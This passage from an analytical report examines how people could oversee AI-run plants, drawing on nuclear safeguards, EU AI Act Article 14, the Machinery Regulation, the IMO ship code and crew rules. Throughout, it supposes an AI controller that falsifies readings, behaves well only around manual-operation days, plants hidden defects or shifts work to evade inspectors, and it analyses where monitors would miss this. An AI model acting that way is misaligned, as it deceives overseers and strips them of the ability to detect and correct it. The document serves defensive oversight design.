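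Resolving a discrepancy in the accounts can also be expensive. By 1994, a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Powder stuck to equipment was a plausible explanation, but the instrument that measured it had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the theft of 8 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes where the work took place, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg.

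The innocent explanation seems to have been largely right, but checking it took two years and $100 million after the case became public. A company whose factory is missing a few tonnes of aluminium would probably write off the loss. At Marshall, Enbridge's controllers had figures showing that far more oil was entering the pipeline than leaving it, and they still explained the difference away. Accounts are useful only if someone decides beforehand how large a discrepancy will stop production, and keeps to that limit.

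### Keeping people able to run the plant

Manual operation provides a fallback and can also reveal interference. At Maroochy, an engineer was changing settings at sewage pumping stations when somebody began changing them back. A staff member who took over part of an AI-run plant could similarly detect interference if a valve moved without an order or a machine behaved differently from its records.

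Planned periods of manual operation would also give managers a baseline to compare with the AI's operation. If a factory made the same products on its manual days but used 5 percent less electricity, its managers would have good reason to ask what the AI was doing with the extra power. A cautious AI could behave perfectly just before and after those days, but it could not easily change what happened while it was disconnected. For the comparison to be useful, the managers would need to record the manual results outside the AI's control.

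Keeping this option means paying for local controls and for people who would otherwise have little to do. The experiments on supervisors suggest that these people also need regular practice. Production may be slower or less efficient while they are in charge. Google avoids some of this cost because simple automatic rules can take over its data center cooling when operators switch off the AI. That is a sensible compromise for a cooling system, but somebody still has to maintain and test the rules.

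A manual control can also fail when people need it. Buncefield's red emergency button had never worked, and any button on a screen depends on the software behind it. At a mine in Western Australia, two workers went to restart driverless trucks by hand after a communications failure, and both trucks moved unexpectedly. Some plants may be impossible to run by hand. A few people can operate pumps and valves, but they could not direct hundreds of warehouse robots. For such a site, the realistic fallback is to stop everything, so its owner should know how long customers can manage without it.

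### Conduct that inspectors cannot count

The IAEA can set a limit of 8 kg for plutonium because it is dangerous in any factory, whoever owns it. Plutonium also emits radiation that instruments can detect, and only certain kinds of plants can make it. A general-purpose factory has no equivalent material to track. A machine tool can cut parts for a water pump or a weapon from the same aluminium, using about the same amount of electricity. The material account would balance in both cases, so an inspector would have to judge what the parts were for.

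Safeguards include some checks on how people use a plant. The IAEA looks for misuse, such as placing undeclared uranium in a reactor to make plutonium. At Rokkasho it also checks the movement of neptunium, another element that could be used in weapons. The operator declares in advance how much neptunium each liquid stream should contain, and inspectors look for deviations. The operator of an unstaffed factory could similarly declare which products the factory would make, on which machines and in what order.

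This would work reasonably well for a factory that makes one kind of phone for years. A factory that changes its products every week would need a new declaration each time, and inspectors might not understand the latest one. Its robots might also rearrange the equipment, so drawings checked during construction would soon be out of date. A company could solve much of this by restricting its AI to a fixed list of products and layouts, but it would lose some of the flexibility it bought the system for.

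Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered nuclear material and activities at sites that governments had not declared, and began to examine each country's activities as a whole. Lyman notes that the agency's director of safeguards conceded that broader legal powers would not ensure that inspectors found every secret site. An AI system that expected an inspection at one factory could order parts from another, or do the design work on rented computers.

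Inspecting an AI-run site should be easier than inspecting a nuclear plant in one respect, because the inspectors are more likely to have the owner's cooperation. The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards considered cooperation among the IAEA, the government and the operator the most important reason for their progress. Lyman objects that an uncooperative government is the case that matters most. The owner of a factory usually wants to know if its AI is misbehaving, and can give inspectors the access that a hostile government would refuse. However, an owner may be less willing to cooperate if an inspection would stop a profitable production line.

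Some dangerous products require ingredients, such as explosives or certain chemicals, that inspectors could count. For these, a limit like the IAEA's 8 kg would make sense, together with seals on the containers and unannounced stock checks. These measures would not help against an AI that built a hidden weakness into ordinary pumps, because those pumps would contain the same materials as good ones.

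## Laws that require human supervision or presence

Nuclear inspectors come from outside the plant, but other rules require the company itself to keep a person in charge of a machine or near it. These rules differ in what that person must be able to see and do, and the two most detailed ones do not apply yet.

| Rule | What the person must be able to see | What the person must be able to do | Status in late 2026 |
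|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enough to detect anomalies and interpret the AI's output | Override the AI or stop it safely | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation, for machines that drive themselves | A complete and accurate view of the machine's movement | Stop it, start it or move it to a safe position | Applies from January 2027 |
| International code for autonomous ships | Depends on the ship's design | Take responsibility for the ship, even from ashore | Voluntary since July 2026 |
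| Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners | Enough to monitor the AI | Step in, and run the plant if the AI fails | Voluntary since December 2025 |
| US rule on train crews | The train and the track, from on board | Run the train and respond to emergencies | Took effect in June 2024 |
| US East Coast port contract | Not specified | Take part in running the equipment | Runs until September 2030 |

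### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. The current wording on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to reverse its output and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

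If an AI system controlling a waterworks pump counted as high-risk, its supplier would have to provide a working way to stop it. Buncefield's emergency button, which had never worked, would have failed that requirement. The operators would also need a display that helped them notice an overfilled tank, but Article 14 does not specify the source of the displayed level, so it could come from the AI itself.

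The law covers fewer plants than its wording might suggest. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) explain that in critical infrastructure it applies to "safety components" used to manage water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, road traffic and digital infrastructure. They add that it allows fully automated operation as long as people can oversee the system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, a system meant only for automation or better performance does not have a safety purpose. An AI meant only to make pumps run efficiently might therefore fall outside Article 14, while the alarm software that monitors the same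 pumps would be covered. A regulator could still include the AI by showing that its failure would endanger people or property.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard, on quality management. Companies therefore have no official standard for what counts as effective oversight.

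Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a model, including those sold later, so a plant could install a pump controller in 2030 that does not meet Article 14 if the supplier first sold that model in November 2027. Many AI systems change so often that they may soon lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

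A weaker duty already applies under the AI Act, which originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Since July, companies only have to take measures to support that understanding, not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change reduces paperwork for small firms, but an operator who does not understand a system is unlikely to notice when it behaves oddly.

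### Machines that drive themselves

Most factory robots and driverless vehicles come under a different law, the Machinery Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2023. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body. Since the July amendment, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, so that manufacturers don't have to satisfy two overlapping laws. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

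The regulation already has a rule for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck in a quarry. Where relevant, the machine must have a "supervisory function", defined as "remote non permanent surveillance". A supervisor receives information and alerts from the machine but does not have to watch it constantly. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its movements and working area, directly or indirectly (presumably a camera would be enough).

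The machine must not be able to run unless its supervisory function is active. This is a good rule for silent failures like the one at FirstEnergy, whose operators did not know that their alarms had stopped working. They would have known at once if the loss of the alarms had visibly stopped something. Nobody could shut down a power grid for that reason, but a quarry can stop a truck. The rule does not catch a function that is active but wrong, like the display at Buncefield, which was on all night.

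The regulation also requires the information to give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and movement. An AI that sent false positions would make the machine break this rule. But the supervisor receives the view from the machine itself, and the section on supervision does not require a second source to check it against. The wording seems to allow both a camera on a pole at the quarry and a camera whose pictures pass through the truck's own software. Only the pole camera would be an independent channel, and only if the AI could not alter its pictures.

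For everyday safety, the regulation relies mainly on the machine, which must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risks require it. Its control system must carry out the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders. This makes sense for preventing collisions, because a remote supervisor would react too slowly, but it does little to stop a truck from carrying out an unauthorized job without hitting anyone.

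Manufacturers are still waiting for official guidance on parts of the Machinery Regulation. IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation*, last updated in November 2026, reports that the explanatory notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished and that the draft on AI safety functions had not been fully approved.

### Ships and control systems

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The voluntary code has been in force since 1 July and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). It applies to these ships even when they have crew aboard, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on an advanced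 draft of the code.

People can operate some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations center ashore. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. An IMO working group agreed in 2023 that the master should also have the means to intervene when necessary.

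A master on the bridge can feel the ship list or smell smoke, but a master ashore depends on telemetry. A coast guard's radar could reveal a false position, but not a fire in the hold. The code is "goal-based", meaning it sets safety aims and leaves designers some freedom in how to meet them. Two approved ships could therefore give their masters very different chances of catching a false report.

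Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships* reports that the code will stay voluntary for at least two years before it can become binding under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. In 2025, the IMO planned to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, so there is still time to learn from trials.

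In December 2025, CISA joined Australia's cybersecurity agency and partners in several other countries in publishing guidance for plants themselves, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance advises plant owners to monitor AI systems, keep people responsible for safety decisions and prepare ways to keep operating if the AI fails. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions, and warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need in an outage. It addresses Bainbridge's worry about lost skills more directly than Article 14 does, but it is voluntary.

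### Two people on a train and dockworkers at a port

Some rules require people to be present regardless of what the equipment can do on its own. In April 2024, the US Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. Exceptions include some small railroads and one-person operations that the agency approves after a risk assessment.

The agency justified the train-crew rule on safety grounds, while rail unions also wanted to protect jobs. Supporters of the rule most often cite the July 2013 accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. An engineer working alone parked an oil train for the night without setting enough handbrakes, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canada's accident investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the disaster, though a second crew member might have noticed the mistake.

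Supporters also point to crews who limited the damage after an accident. At Casselton, North Dakota, in December 2013, railroad workers helped pull undamaged tank cars away from an oil fire. This is evidence that crews can be useful in an emergency, but it does not show how many people are needed. When the agency first proposed a crew rule, in 2016, it admitted that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. Ore trains in the Pilbara run with nobody aboard, but they cross a remote region on a private network, so their record is not conclusive for trains passing through American towns.

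The port contract is mainly about jobs. The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024, mainly over pay and automation. The six-year contract that followed bars fully automated equipment, which it describes as equipment without human interaction. Port companies can introduce semi-automated equipment under terms designed to protect the workforce. The contract is a private agreement between employers and a union, so the two sides can change it in 2030.

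Both rules might help catch an AI that hides its conduct, though neither was written for that purpose. A conductor who sees a signal or a dockworker who sees a container in the wrong place does not depend on the software's report. These workers are an independent source of information, as the baristas at Andon Labs' café were when they questioned the AI manager's egg order. However, the port contract requires only human interaction with the equipment. A worker at a screen in another building might meet that requirement but would see only what the system displayed.

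Requiring people to be on site can also put them in danger. In Western Australia's mines, many of the accidents with driverless trucks involved people near the machines. A rule that put a guard in every automated mine would add someone who could witness misbehavior but could also be hurt. In an ordinary warehouse the danger is smaller, and the main cost of such a rule is wages.

### Blame without control

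Supporters of supervision duties argue that they preserve people's skill, their authority to intervene, and a chance that somebody notices a problem. The wording of the rules supports some of these claims better than others. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the AI, but it doesn't require them to practise running the plant. Under the Machinery Regulation, the supervisory function of a driverless truck does not include driving it, so supervision alone would not maintain driving skill. Train crews keep their skills because they run trains every day.

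Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, objects that such laws assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Green argued that the evidence mostly shows they can't. Worse, Green wrote, an agency can adopt a flawed system, put a person nominally in charge and then "shirk accountability" for the harm. Wilson and colleagues quote that phrase and call the misleading use of language about human oversight "humanwashing".

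Wilson and colleagues also describe a legal incentive for token human involvement. Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a company may be able to avoid them by involving a person, however little that person does. A company can't avoid Article 14 in the same way, because the article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". It also places the first duty on the supplier, who must make oversight possible. On paper, these requirements address much of the criticism.

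A company could still end up with a supervisor in name only, because neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation's section on supervision limits how many machines one person may oversee. A controller responsible for 200 trucks might have a good display and a working stop button but no time to use them. Article 14 also requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", which a company and a regulator could interpret very differently.

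The criticism applies better to the ship code, under which a master ashore keeps overall responsibility even if the ship's telemetry is false. If the ship ran aground after an AI had reported a safe course, the master would have to explain an accident that nobody ashore could have foreseen. A court might well be lenient, but the code does more to identify who is responsible than to ensure that person knows what is happening on the ship.

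Green would keep human oversight, but he proposed that before adopting a system, an agency should have to show evidence that people can supervise it effectively. For a plant, that would mean testing the operators on false readings before removing staff from the site.

### When a supervisor makes things worse

A different objection is that a person can make a reliable system less reliable. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and when the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can do worse than the AI and still do better than an unaided person.

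A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI gives a plant 10,000 commands, of which 100 are wrong. A supervisor catches half of the wrong ones but also blocks 1 percent of the 9,900 good ones, or 99. That leaves 50 wrong commands and adds 99 needless interruptions, so total errors rise from 100 to 149. Whether the supervisor is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

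supervision helps if: wrong commands caught × cost of each > good commands blocked × cost of each

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the supervisor does more harm than good, since 50 is less than 99, but the supervisor is clearly worth having if a wrong command floods a valley and a needless stop loses an hour's production. The Machinery Regulation makes supervision more worthwhile by limiting the supervisor to simple actions, such as stopping the machine, that usually do little harm when taken by mistake. Article 14, however, lets people override any output, and wrongly overriding a chemical reactor's cooling could be as dangerous as anything the AI did.

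Some tasks are also too fast for people. Sharma and Pursiainen cite balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, and accept full automation there if engineers build in other safeguards. They want people to approve decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure. This division seems sensible, although they acknowledge that stress and overload impair human judgment in a crisis.

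These arguments assume that the supervisor can catch some of the wrong commands. If an AI falsifies the readings, the supervisor may catch almost no wrong commands but still block good ones as often as before. By the formula above, the supervisor would then do more harm than good. A supervision rule therefore protects against an AI that misreports only to the extent that it guarantees the supervisor accurate information.

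### Independent readings and planted faults

Neither Article 14 nor the Machinery Regulation's section on supervision requires an independent channel. The ship code and CISA's guidance are voluntary, so they cannot require one either. The EU rules cover deceptive AI in general terms, since false reports would be "unexpected performance" under Article 14 and would not give an "accurate view" under the Machinery Regulation. But they treat false reporting as a fault that a supervisor could find with the tools provided, and the supervisor might miss it if those tools depend on the AI.

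Article 14 contains one strict check on what people are told. When an AI identifies a person by face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. A similar rule might have helped at Marshall, where several people agreed to restart a pipeline based on one analyst's opinion. Such a rule would not help if both people had to rely on the same altered data.

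The EU wording also does not require companies to plant faults and measure whether supervisors notice them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities could check compliance with Article 14. Checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works, while experiments with real supervisors are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting. A checklist could confirm that a control room has a stop button and that its staff attended a course, but only a test could show how long they take to notice that a tank's reading has frozen. Given how many trained students accepted a wrong diagnosis after opening all the right readings, some control rooms would probably pass a checklist even though their staff could not do the job.

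Sharma and Pursiainen identify another approach, closer to existing practice. They note that the AI Act's oversight measures can include built-in limits that the system cannot override, and that ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report, discusses non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. A simple example is a float switch on a tank, which limits what a deceptive AI can do even if nobody detects the deception. However, the supervisor would not learn from the switch that the AI has been lying.

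The EU rules are unfinished and could still be made stronger. The Commission has until August 2028 to put the new machinery requirements in place, and most of the AI Act's standards are still in development. Both could require that at least one measurement of each dangerous quantity reach the supervisor by a route the AI cannot alter, and that companies regularly plant false readings and record how long people take to notice. This might be excessive for a small quarry with two driverless trucks. But a separate gauge and a few drills a year would cost little at a plant that could flood a valley or poison a river, compared with the damage they might prevent.
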